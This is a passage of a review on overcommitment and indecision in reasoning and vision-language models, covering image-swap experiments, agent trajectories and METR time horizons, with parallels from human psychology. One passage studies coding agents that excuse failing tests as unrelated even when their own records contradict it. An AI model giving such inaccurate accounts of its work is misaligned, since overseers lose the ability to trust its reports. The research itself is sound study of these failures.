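| Reduced text | 55.0% | 7.2% | 47.8 | 59.6% | 16.7% | 43.0 |
| Vision-intensive | 53.4% | 7.2% | 46.2 | 48.1% | 15.4% | 32.8 |
| Vision-dominant | 48.9% | 9.4% | 39.4 | 46.9% | 17.1% | 29.8 |
| Image only | 49.4% | 14.8% | 34.6 | 51.6% | 30.7% | 20.9 |

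The paper states that net gain falls towards the image-only version in the Qwen3-VL reasoning models but rises in instruction-tuned models. However, the counts for the instruction-tuned 8B model show its net gain falling by more than half. InternVL3.5's reasoning models had modest gains in every version, slightly larger in the more visual ones.

Both Qwen models corrected fewer wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones on the image-only version than on the text-dominant version. They were worse at telling which answers to change. A single scale from overcommitment to indecision can't explain this, because if the image had only made the models more or less willing to change their answers, both rates should have moved in the same direction.

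A model can have a larger net gain than another and still finish less accurate. On the text-dominant version, the reasoning-trained model had a net gain of 55.9 points but finished with 70.4% right, while the instruction-tuned model finished with 77.5%. The reasoning-trained model started at 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a wrong guess is probably easier to repair than a reasoned mistake. Net gain also leaves out starting accuracy, which determines how many answers can be repaired or spoiled. If 90% of answers start right, a repair rate of 30% and a spoil rate of 10% give a net gain of 20 points, but accuracy falls by 6 points.

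### Depth-first and breadth-first reasoning

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Slower Isn't Truer*, give a similar account of overcommitment. They liken reasoning models to a depth-first search in computer science, which follows one path to its end before trying another, and chat models, which answer quickly, to a breadth-first search, which looks a short way along every path first. In their view, reasoning models choose one interpretation of an image and elaborate on it even if it is wrong, while chat models consider several and are more cautious.

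The benchmark has 5,000 images, most of which annotators selected because they were misleading. Each image comes with a plain question, a question with a misleading suggestion, and a question that follows a false argument. In one example, the false argument is that modern horses are as intelligent as five-year-old children, and the question is whether horses can play the accordion while sitting. Across more than 50 models, average accuracy fell from 81.9% on the plain questions to 55.4% with a misleading suggestion and 45.0% after a false argument. Reasoning models generally lost more of their preference for the correct option than the chat models they were built from.

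Fang and colleagues first tested the depth-first account by comparing calibration, because they expected a model that builds on one interpretation to become overconfident. Calibration error was 0.325 for the reasoning model QVQ-72B and 0.188 for its chat counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Second, they prompted five chat models to reason step by step, which lowered their accuracy by 2.8 to 8.3 points.

The second test changes the reasoning while keeping the model the same, and it shows that step-by-step reasoning can hurt accuracy on misleading questions. But neither test measures how many interpretations a model considered. A model that kept switching between interpretations could also lose accuracy, and calibration error can rise simply because accuracy falls. A short answer also doesn't show that a chat model compared several possibilities. The evidence for depth-first reasoning itself comes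 mainly from the researchers' reading of the responses.

### Replacing the image

A more direct test of overcommitment is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, did this with 800 pairs of nearly identical images that have different correct answers. After a model had reasoned about one image in a pair, the researchers swapped in the other, kept the written reasoning, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue.

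All 15 models became less accurate, and most reasoning-trained versions lost far more accuracy than the corresponding instruction-tuned ones. These are some of the results:

| Model | Instruction-tuned: normal | After swap | Reasoning-trained: normal | After swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% | 46.6% | 76.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% | 61.8% | 84.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% | 61.3% | 88.8% | 34.1% |
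| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3% | 29.0% | 79.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 27.4% |

The new images weren't much harder than the original ones. The paper defines normal accuracy as accuracy on the new image, but the figures it uses match those it lists elsewhere for the original. Using the figures listed for the new image would reduce the largest Qwen model's drop from 55 points to about 50, which hardly changes the finding.

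Shi and colleagues then ended the model's turn and had a user ask it to check the image again. The largest Qwen model's accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, even though the old reasoning was still in the context. They conclude that the failure is in control, not capability, because the model could read the new image when a user asked it to, but its own sentence about checking didn't make it read the image.

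Attention measurements support this explanation. Attention determines how much weight a model gives to earlier text and parts of an image when it computes the next token. In one layer of the largest model, attention to the image increased by 1.07 points after the model's own checking sentence and by 2.21 after the user's request. Doubling the attention weights on the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%, recovering almost half of the loss.

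This is unusually good evidence of overcommitment because the model has the correct evidence and can use it, but still gives a wrong answer. However, images don't normally change in the middle of a trace, so relying on an earlier reading is usually reasonable. The user's request also gives the model a reason to suspect that something is wrong and a new turn in which to answer. The results therefore don't show how often a model would fail to correct its own misreading of an unchanged image.

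Accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the old reasoning. They attribute the drop to the length of the retained reasoning, but a longer portion also contains more of the old conclusion. A long trace that hadn't yet reached an answer might reduce accuracy less.

### Right answers that later disappear

*Thinking Past the Answer* tested five vision-language reasoning models on six benchmarks and made them answer after every line of reasoning. It found harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches a right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one.

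The researchers compared normal accuracy with the accuracy of stopping at the first correct forced answer. Stopping there raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. The abstract gives a maximum gain of 21%, but the paper also reports a gain of 23.3 points for one model, R1-VL, on the MathVision benchmark. The same rule raised Qwen3's text-only accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 55.8% to 77.9%.

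Nobody could use this stopping rule in practice, because applying it requires the correct answer. It also can't reduce accuracy. If any forced answer in the trace is right, the rule counts the question as solved, and if none is right, the final answer was wrong anyway. The gain is therefore exactly the share of traces in which a right answer appeared but the final answer was wrong.

Some of those right answers may be lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five independent attempts, and a 94% chance in ten. The real effect is smaller because forced answers from overlapping parts of one trace aren't independent, but each stopping point still gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

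The researchers reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, yet the rate of harmful overthinking was lower there (0.11) than on free-form questions (0.24). Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain everything. But the two groups contained different questions, and harder questions with longer traces have more stopping points. A fairer test would use the same questions in both formats and count a right answer only if it persisted for several steps.

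The chance that a right answer was still in place fell to about 0.2 after roughly 100 further lines. But only very long traces continue for that many lines, so the later points on this curve come from a different mix of traces than the earlier ones, as in the study by Zhou, Rong and Lin.

Stopping as soon as an answer had stayed the same for a few steps lowered accuracy instead, from 66.5% to 64.3% when five matching steps were required and to 63.2% when two were. The paper also reports that the five-step rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%, which is hard to accept. Accuracy plus harmful overthinking gives the share of traces that reached the right answer at some point, and that share would rise from 76.6% to 82.7%. Cutting traces short can't add right answers to them, so the two rates probably come from different traces or use different denominators.

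To find out why models abandoned right answers, the researchers had another model compare the last correct point in each trace with the final answer. In 4,842 such cases, most errors were visual or logical, and calculation errors were not the largest category for any combination of model and benchmark. In one visual error, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misread the right side of the picture and changed its answer to five.

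### Visual forgetting

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, argue that models gradually stop using the image as their reasoning gets longer, which they call "visual forgetting". On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual details, accuracy rose early in the reasoning but ended more than 2 points below its peak.

Tian and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify the errors of the model Vision-R1, and it labeled 55.2% as perceptual and 33.1% as logical. They report that stopping earlier could have corrected 32.35% of the perceptual errors, but elsewhere they write that it could have corrected the majority. The two statements agree if 32.35% is a share of all errors, which would be about 59% of the perceptual ones. Either way, they counted an error as recoverable if any earlier forced answer was right, so lucky guesses inflate the figure here too.

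Attention to the image fell as the reasoning continued. Some decline is expected because the text grows while the image stays the same size. Showing the image again at four points in the trace raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points, and prompts to look back at it helped less. Because these interventions changed accuracy, they are better evidence than the falling attention that inattention to the image causes errors, but they explain only a small part of the models' errors.

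Tian and colleagues then developed Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), a training method that rewards models for continuing to use the image. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each training image without seeing the question. During training, the researchers cut each trace at 20 random points and have the model judge one of these claims at each point. Later judgements count more. If point k is at position aₖ in a trace of length T, its weight is

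wₖ = exp(1.5 × aₖ/T).

Suppose there are three tests, at 10%, 50% and 90% of the trace. Their weights are 1.16, 2.12 and 3.86. If the model fails only the last test, its perception score is 0.46, and if it fails only the first, its score is 0.84. The total reward is

accuracy + correct format + 0.1 × perception score,

but the model receives the perception reward only if its final answer is right. Otherwise, it could earn the reward by writing very short traces in which there was little time to forget the image.

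The 7-billion-parameter model trained with VAPO averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for the best earlier models of the same size. The earlier models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of VAPO. Tian and colleagues also varied the number of tests during training, starting from zero. Accuracy increased with more tests and leveled off at around 20, which is better evidence that the perception reward itself helps.

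VAPO makes a model better at judging claims it is given about an image. The swap experiment suggests that models already use the image well when told to, but often fail to do so unprompted. VAPO's better benchmark results suggest that its training carries over somewhat to unprompted use, and repeating the swap test on a VAPO model would measure this directly. Newer methods try to reward unprompted use of the image. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) gives extra weight to visually grounded tokens, especially late in the trace, and *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) rewards text whose dependence on the image persists in the text that follows.

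### Distracting objects

An image can also mislead a model without making its reasoning longer. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant objects to pictures and diagrams and tested four reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared responses of different lengths to the same question.

Adding objects to the image lowered accuracy but hardly changed the length of the traces. In the object-recognition task, accuracy fell most when the added object suggested another category, as a birdcage did next to a vehicle. Irrelevant text in the question lengthened the traces and lowered accuracy, as Gema and colleagues had found with text-only models. When Bae and colleagues placed irrelevant text inside the image, its effect was more like that of an added object. The effect therefore depended more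 on where the distraction appeared than on whether it was text.

In the object-recognition task, accuracy depended strongly on which objects a trace described. It was above 97% when fewer than 20% of the described features belonged to the distracting objects, and close to zero when more than half did. To test whether the descriptions influenced the answer or only supported one the model had already chosen, the researchers prevented the final answer from attending to parts of the trace. Accuracy rose when they blocked the description of the distracting objects and fell when they blocked the description of the correct object, so the written descriptions did influence the answer.

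Prompting the model to focus on the main object improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 points on these images. In these cases, the model starts from the wrong visual evidence, and its reasoning trace may not be unusually long or show obvious switching. Measures based on length or switching would then miss the failure.

### When the image and text disagree

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also gave models misleading hints on problems they could usually solve from the image alone. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated the length of a line as 2√3 and confirmed it by a second method. It then answered 6, because the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor had chosen that answer. Another model was asked whether the reasoning was based on the image and judged that it was, which was true of most of the trace but not of the final answer.

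Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, studied such conflicts inside the network. They showed six models an image of a red square, for example, together with text implying that the square was blue. They first measured each model's entropy when it had only the text (Hₜ) or only the image (Hᵥ), and compared the two with

2(Hₜ − Hᵥ)/(Hₜ + Hᵥ).

If the entropy is 0.4 for the text and 1.2 for the image, the result is −1, which means the model is more certain about the text. As this number rose, every model became less likely to follow the text. The point at which a model followed each source half the time showed its preference. The Qwen models still favored the image when the text was somewhat easier, while the LLaVA models were neutral or favored the text.

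Close to that balance point, the leading answer switched repeatedly between "red" and "blue" across the layers of the network, which are the successive stages of computation that produce a single token. Zhang and colleagues call this oscillation. It doesn't show a model switching answers from one reasoning step to the next, and a model could oscillate internally and still write a short, decisive answer.

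*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) also compared answers across layers, but found one reversal instead of repeated switching. In failed cases, the answer supported by the image led in the early and middle layers, and the answer supported by the text overtook it in the late ones. These results were averages, which could hide repeated switching in individual cases. Both studies show that a model can lose correct visual information while producing a single token, before any long reasoning begins.

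### Commitment or perception?

Many of these errors begin with perception. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split image problems into smaller tasks, some that required reading the image and others that required only reasoning in text. Models were about 20 points less accurate on the visual tasks. Errors in reasoning about visual information accounted for over 80% of failures on logic problems. Prompting models to reason step by step raised average accuracy by 6.1 points on mathematics but lowered it by 4.8 points on counting objects and 4.6 on locating them.

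The models in the swap experiment could read the new images, so perception alone can't explain why they failed. Jin and colleagues found a pattern that helps explain it. Models questioned their written reasoning most often in the middle of a trace, but they questioned their reading of the image less and less as the trace went on. When the researchers hid essential parts of an image, models expressed more doubt but still seldom declined to answer.

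One failure can involve both perception and commitment, since the first concerns the kind of mistake and the second concerns how the model treats an answer or interpretation. A model may misread a diagram and never check it again, which is a perceptual error followed by overcommitment. It may also read the diagram correctly and then abandon the right answer because of a later misreading. Most plausibly, poor perception causes many of the initial errors, and they persist because the model does not re-examine the image well enough. None of the studies measured how many failures fall into each group.

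The same model can be both overcommitted and indecisive. VL-Rethinker lost 29.3 points of accuracy when Shi and colleagues replaced the image, because it relied too heavily on its earlier reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* found that it also reached a right answer and then abandoned it in 11.1% of traces, though some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

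## Records of agents at work

An agent is a model that acts in an environment over many steps, for example by running code, and sees the result of each action. Researchers call the record of its actions and their results a trajectory.

An agent's environment can help with both overcommitment and indecision. In a reasoning trace, the model has to find its own mistakes, and it may check a wrong answer and approve it. An agent can run a test, which fails if the code is wrong, whatever the model expects. But a wrong action can close off later options. A model that drops an algebraic approach can return to it because the text is still in its context, while an agent that has overwritten a file or used up its steps may be unable to recover.

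Suppose a program misreads dates because it swaps the day and the month, but an agent suspects the time-zone conversion. It edits the conversion, and the test still fails. An overcommitted agent edits the conversion four more times. An undecided agent starts checking the order of day and month, switches to the database before running the test, and then abandons that too. Indecision about which tool to use is probably rarer, since forced answers on tool choice almost never changed.

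### Planning instead of acting

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, an early study of agents, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) used "overthinking" in a different sense, to mean relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from the environment. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, using the same agent software for each. The abstract reports 4,018 trajectories, but the results section reports 3,908.

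Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory and gave it a score from 0 (always acts and waits for the result) to 10 (relies entirely on its own reasoning). It didn't know whether the fix had worked. Four experts also scored 20 trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. The scoring looks for three patterns, which fit the earlier four-way table only in part:

| Pattern | What the agent does | Which failure it is |
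|---|---|---|
| Analysis paralysis | Writes elaborate plans and carries out little of them | Indecision if it keeps dropping workable plans, otherwise neither |
| Several actions at once | Issues a chain of dependent actions without waiting for the first result | Neither |
| Early exit | Ends the task without checking the result | Overcommitment if it wrongly assumes success, indecision if it gives up on a workable approach |

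An agent that issues several actions at once may have the right approach, but it hasn't yet seen the evidence that could change that approach. The early exit category includes two opposite failures, and the judge is told to give both a high score.

The score also doesn't penalize repeating a failed action, the plainest form of overcommitment. In one example given to the judge, an agent applies the same failed fix three times and scores 0, the best possible score, because it waited for feedback each time. The explanation given is "Stuck in a loop is good". Alternating between two operations is also acceptable. The agent that edited the time-zone conversion five times would therefore score 0 as well.

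Each one-point increase in score was associated with a resolution rate 7.9 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 15.9 percentage points lower for other models. For the other models, the reported fit (R² = 0.839, p = 0.010) matches what six data points would give, so each data point is evidently one model's average. The smaller models had higher scores, and they would probably solve fewer issues anyway. Model ability therefore probably confounds this result, as question difficulty did in studies of written reasoning.

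Cuadron and colleagues list average scores of 3.5 for the reasoning models and 2.2 for the others, a ratio of 1.6, though they describe the reasoning models' scores as nearly three times as high. More reasoning didn't raise the score of OpenAI's o1, which averaged 2.77 at low reasoning effort and 2.43 at high effort. When o1 could issue actions through built-in function calling, its high-effort score fell to 1.05 and its resolution rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Much of the behavior that seemed to come from the model therefore depended on the interface.

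The researchers also used the score to choose between attempts at the same issue, which keeps the model and the task fixed.

| o1 configuration | Issues resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, one attempt | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, lower-scoring of two attempts | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, lowest-scoring of three attempts | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| High effort, one attempt | 29.1% | $1,400 |

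Picking one of two attempts at random would leave the success rate at about 21%, so the 6.3-point gain shows that the score carries information about success. If each attempt succeeds 21% of the time, exactly one of the two can succeed on at most 42% of issues. Selecting by score must therefore have picked the successful attempt in at least 65% of those cases. But much of the gain could come from discarding attempts where the agent quit early without a fix, since these get high scores and always fail.

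### Attractive first moves

An agent can also go wrong by choosing an action that looks good now but does damage later. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a person and a birthplace. The agent answers a question by following links from one entity to the next. Every graph contained a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

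The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next move, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. The single-step method takes the move with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths, but ranks them by the same immediate scores. Lookahead simulates two steps ahead for each possible move. Their planner, FLARE, simulates 16 paths of up to three steps, and a language model compares where they lead. FLARE uses those comparisons to revise its estimate of each first move, makes only the best one, and then plans again.

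The researchers tested for shortsighted choices by identifying "traps", which are first moves that score well immediately but make the answer unreachable or much further away. A better first move was always available.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
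| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The trap rates probably cover only questions that contain a trap. On the WebQSP dataset, the single-step method chose a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of its first errors. If those rates applied to all questions, its accuracy could be at most about 51%, but its reported accuracy was at least 73.8% with every model and agent framework.

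When the researchers forced a correct first move, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. The first move clearly matters, but the failures after a trap are partly built into the definition, because some traps make the answer unreachable. Overcommitment requires a way out that the agent could have taken, so a recovery rate of 5.4% may reflect the environment as much as the agent. FLARE's higher recovery rate suggests that some errors were reversible, though its first errors came later and may have been less serious.

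Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one move scores 0.9 and leads to no reward, while another scores 0.6 and leads to a reward of M. The single-step method takes the first move and gets nothing, however large M is. Beam search also fails if enough higher-scoring moves push the right one out of the beam. In some of these cases, looking one step ahead is enough to find the reward.

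The proof assumes that the immediate score doesn't reflect what comes later. A reasoning model can consider consequences before it moves, but the graph experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which aren't reasoning models. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, almost the same as FLARE's 77.8%. A tree search that committed to its full plan succeeded 73.5% of the time. FLARE, which replans after every action, completed about nine more tasks in 200 than the tree search, so replanning may help, but the evidence is weak.

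### Loops among the remaining failures

The researchers then read 50 failed runs per method on each of three datasets and assigned each run one main cause: an attractive but damaging early move, a dead end, a loop through places the agent had already visited, or stopping too soon. Damaging early moves dominated the failures of the single-step method and beam search. They were least common under FLARE, where loops and early stops made up a larger share of the failures.

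A larger share doesn't mean that loops became more frequent, because FLARE failed less often overall. These are the failure rates, averaged over four models and two agent frameworks:

| Dataset | Single step | FLARE | Single step ÷ FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 40.2% | 28.2% | 1.43 |
| WebQSP | 21.8% | 10.1% | 2.16 |
| GrailQA | 23.5% | 12.2% | 1.93 |

Suppose loops caused 10% of single-step failures on WebQSP and 20% of FLARE's. Loops would then have ended 2.2% of all single-step runs and 2.0% of all FLARE runs, making them slightly rarer under FLARE even though their share of failures had doubled. On WebQSP, loops became more frequent only if that share grew by a factor of more than 2.16, the break-even point given in the last column.

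A change of that size is barely detectable with samples of 50. If 10 of 50 failures are loops, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 11% to 33%. Each run is also assigned a single cause, so a run in which the agent falls into a trap and then circles inside it might be counted as a damaging early move rather than a loop. With fewer traps, a larger share of the remaining loops would be counted as loops.

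The one-scale account predicts that reducing one failure increases the other. A shift from early commitment to loops is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, because loops can become a larger share of failures without becoming more frequent. Loops are also ambiguous, because an agent that keeps returning to the same places may be defending one idea or wavering between two.

### After a failed test

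Newer studies of coding agents look more closely at what an agent does when its approach isn't working. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) gives a judging model rules for runs in which an agent has kept to an ineffective strategy. The agent counts as changing its strategy if it revises its working hypothesis in light of what it has observed, but not if it only makes small variations on the same command or switches to another tool for the same purpose. For example, an agent that rewrites a time-zone conversion with a different editor hasn't changed its strategy.

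*FeatureArc* (2026) examines agents' common excuse that a failing test is unrelated to their changes or was already failing. It labels each claim by whether a test of the original code supports it, the agent never checked it, or the agent's own record contradicts it. The last case is unusually clear evidence of overcommitment, because the agent has already seen the facts that should have changed its mind.

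*Failure as a Process* (2026) finds the decisive error in each failed run, classifies its cause, and describes what the agent does once the failure has "locked in", meaning that the run can no longer be saved, not that the agent is attached to an idea. The study also records whether the agent explicitly recognizes that something has gone wrong. An agent that recognizes this and carries on may have run out of ideas rather than be defending a wrong one.

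The first two sets of labels apply only when something is already wrong, so they cover just the bottom row of the four-way table. They can separate overcommitment from useful revision, but they don't cover cases where an agent abandoned a good approach. Overcommitment may seem to be agents' typical failure partly because these labels are designed to detect it.

Comparing runs could reveal more indecision. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) sort the actions in each run into nine types and use fixed rules to flag problems such as search loops and skipped checks. They also align pairs of runs to find where they diverge. If two agents start with the same approach and only the one that keeps it succeeds, the other probably dropped it too early.

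Run length is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which the failed runs of three coding agents were 12–82% longer than the successful ones. It also warns that such comparisons mix the effects of the model with those of the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and limits its steps. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the relationship between length and success changes direction depending on whether the analysis controls for the agent or for task difficulty.

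An invented example shows how this can happen. Each agent makes 100 attempts:

| | Successful runs | Average steps | Failed runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 70 | 38 | 30 | 46 |
| Hasty agent | 40 | 14 | 60 | 18 |
| **Both** | **110** | **29.3** | **90** | **27.3** |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, but across all agents combined, failed runs are shorter, because most failures come from the agent that always works quickly. A long run could therefore mean that the agent is stuck or that it is being thorough.

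The order of an agent's actions was more informative. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates*, agents succeeded more often if they gathered context before editing and put effort into checking. Whether an agent read first or edited first was visible within its first ten steps. Agents also kept the same habits on simple and complex tasks, which is inflexibility across tasks rather than defence of one wrong idea within a run. This consistency is compatible with the token-probability results, where the same model received different failure labels on different datasets, because those datasets ranged from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level science, while these tasks were all coding.

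### Applying older results to current agents

Agents have improved greatly since o1 attempted these software issues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the improvement with time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, however long the agent itself takes.

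The longest 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

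A simplified calculation gives a sense of the change. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate per hour of human work, an agent with a horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability

0.5^(t/h).

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete about 3% of five-hour tasks, and one with a 40-hour horizon (a work week) about 92%. The rate of fatal errors would have fallen by a factor of 40. Failure rates from early 2025 therefore can't be applied to the best current agents on this kind of work. But horizons are based only on final successes, so agents could have improved by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them. Horizons also don't show whether the agents that still fail look stuck or scattered.

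Progress is less dramatic on the tasks that AI companies give their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on agents doing research inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), these agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam estimates from company data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference may come from tasks that no agent could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

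Feedback could explain part of the gap. A failing test can refute a wrong idea about code, but no test shows whether a research direction is promising. Faisal describes a METR task in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge. None of the evaluations was good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. The scores don't show whether the models had stuck with a poor design or kept changing it. Agents have to rely more on their own judgement in this kind of work, so the older findings about reasoning traces may apply better to it than to coding tasks with reliable tests.

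## Changes of mind in people and language models

Psychologists studied overcommitment and indecision in people long before reasoning models existed. Their experiments can't show what happens inside a language model, but they address the same question of whether staying with a choice too long and leaving it too soon are separate failures, two ends of one scale, or partly a result of how they are measured.

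### Sticking with a familiar method

Luchins (1942), in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, asked people to measure an exact amount of water with three unmarked jars. In one early problem, jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B and pour out enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same method, B − A − 2C, solves all the practice problems.

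In a later problem, jars A, B and C hold 23, 49 and 3 units, and the goal is 20. The practiced method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling A and then filling C from it is simpler, since 23 − 3 = 20. Many people kept using the longer method, as Bilalic and McLeod (2014) describe. People who hadn't done the practice problems nearly always used the shorter one.

The longer, practiced method is inefficient, but it gives the right answer. A problem it can't solve is a better test of overcommitment. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* ends with a problem that has jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25. The practiced method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, but the goal can be reached with 28 − 3 = 25. Some people gave up on problems like this and called them impossible. When Luchins put schoolchildren under heavy time pressure, only 3 of 98 solved such a problem,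 and 58% failed even without the pressure.

Crooks and McNeil (2009) found in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* that more practice with the old method makes people do worse. The closest equivalent in a language model is a habit from training, such as o3's trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. The practice effect is a weaker parallel to a model defending an idea it first had two thousand tokens earlier.

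People can also get stuck within a single problem, without any earlier success. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* cites a study of another puzzle in which people who failed repeated their unsuccessful moves more often than people who succeeded. It suggests that repeating a failed strategy can create a fixed way of thinking. But people who haven't found the solution also have more time to repeat themselves. Comparisons of right and wrong reasoning traces have the same problem.

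Looking for alternatives doesn't always help. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes recordings of people thinking aloud during water-jar problems. They kept starting with the wrong element even when they were searching for another solution. Counting their attempts would make them look more flexible than they were. Similarly, a model's reasoning trace can contain "alternatively" many times and still keep returning to one idea.

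### Premature closure in medicine

A doctor can also settle on a diagnosis too early. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* notes that inadequate knowledge doesn't explain most errors by doctors. The best-known evidence comes from *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which reviewed 100 cases of diagnostic error. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died.

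The reviewers judged that seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, they found 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. Faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74 of the 100 cases and faults in the organization to 65, so at least 46 cases involved both. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which the doctor stopped considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was uncommon.

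The review can't show how often stopping early leads to a wrong diagnosis, because it included only errors. If doctors stopped at their first idea in 90% of correct diagnoses and 90% of wrong ones, premature closure would appear in 90% of the errors without explaining any of them. The reviewers also knew the correct diagnosis, which makes a neglected alternative look more reasonable than it may have seemed at the time.

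### The need for closure

Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated Closing of the Mind*, proposed a theory of the need for closure that covers both overcommitment and indecision. This need is the desire for a definite answer instead of continued uncertainty. It leads people to "seize" on early information to reach an answer quickly, and to "freeze" on that answer by protecting it from later information. People who want to avoid closure suspend judgement, look for more alternatives and find fault with each conclusion. Time pressure, noise and fatigue increase the need for closure, while fear of a serious mistake reduces it.

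This account places people on a single scale, but their position on it doesn't determine how often they change their minds. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem (1993) had people discuss a legal case with a partner, some of them in a noisy room to raise their need for closure. Noise made people harder to persuade if they already had information to base an opinion on, but easier to persuade if they didn't. A strong need for closure could therefore look like indecision early on and overcommitment later.

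The questionnaire that measures the need for closure may measure several traits. Neuberg, Judice and West (1997) found that its questions about decisiveness measure something different from its questions about order and predictability.

### Early success and persistence

In *Confidence Freeze*, Zhang and He (2026) tested whether early success makes people persist after a rule changes. In the first experiment, 99 people repeatedly chose between two options. One paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these rates swapped four times during 50 trials. Before that, everyone had ten practice trials, which paid off 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

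After the first swap, the early-success group stayed with the losing option for an average of 3.2 consecutive losses, against 1.8 in the other group. Episodes in which a person's confidence fell but their choice stayed the same were also more common after early success (38% against 12%). Overconfidence alone doesn't explain these episodes. In a later experiment, a prompt to pause and reflect reduced the average run of losses from 3.4 to 2.3.

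Zhang and He report that the same people moved between persistence and ready switching, so they describe persistence as a temporary state rather than a personality trait. Their evidence for this is weaker, and includes example records from individual participants and a statistical model showing that sensitivity to losses varied. But the model measures differences between people, not changes within each person.

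Chance alone would also make a consistent person look changeable. Suppose someone always has a 35% chance of switching after a loss. Ignoring any wins in between, that person would switch after the first loss 35% of the time and stay through four losses 18% of the time (0.65⁴). Over four switches, they would have a 54% chance of staying through four losses at least once.

The paper is also a rough draft. The abstract reports an average of 6.2 losses, but the results section reports 3.2, and some statistics are still placeholders such as "X.XX". The group difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

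### One control setting or two?

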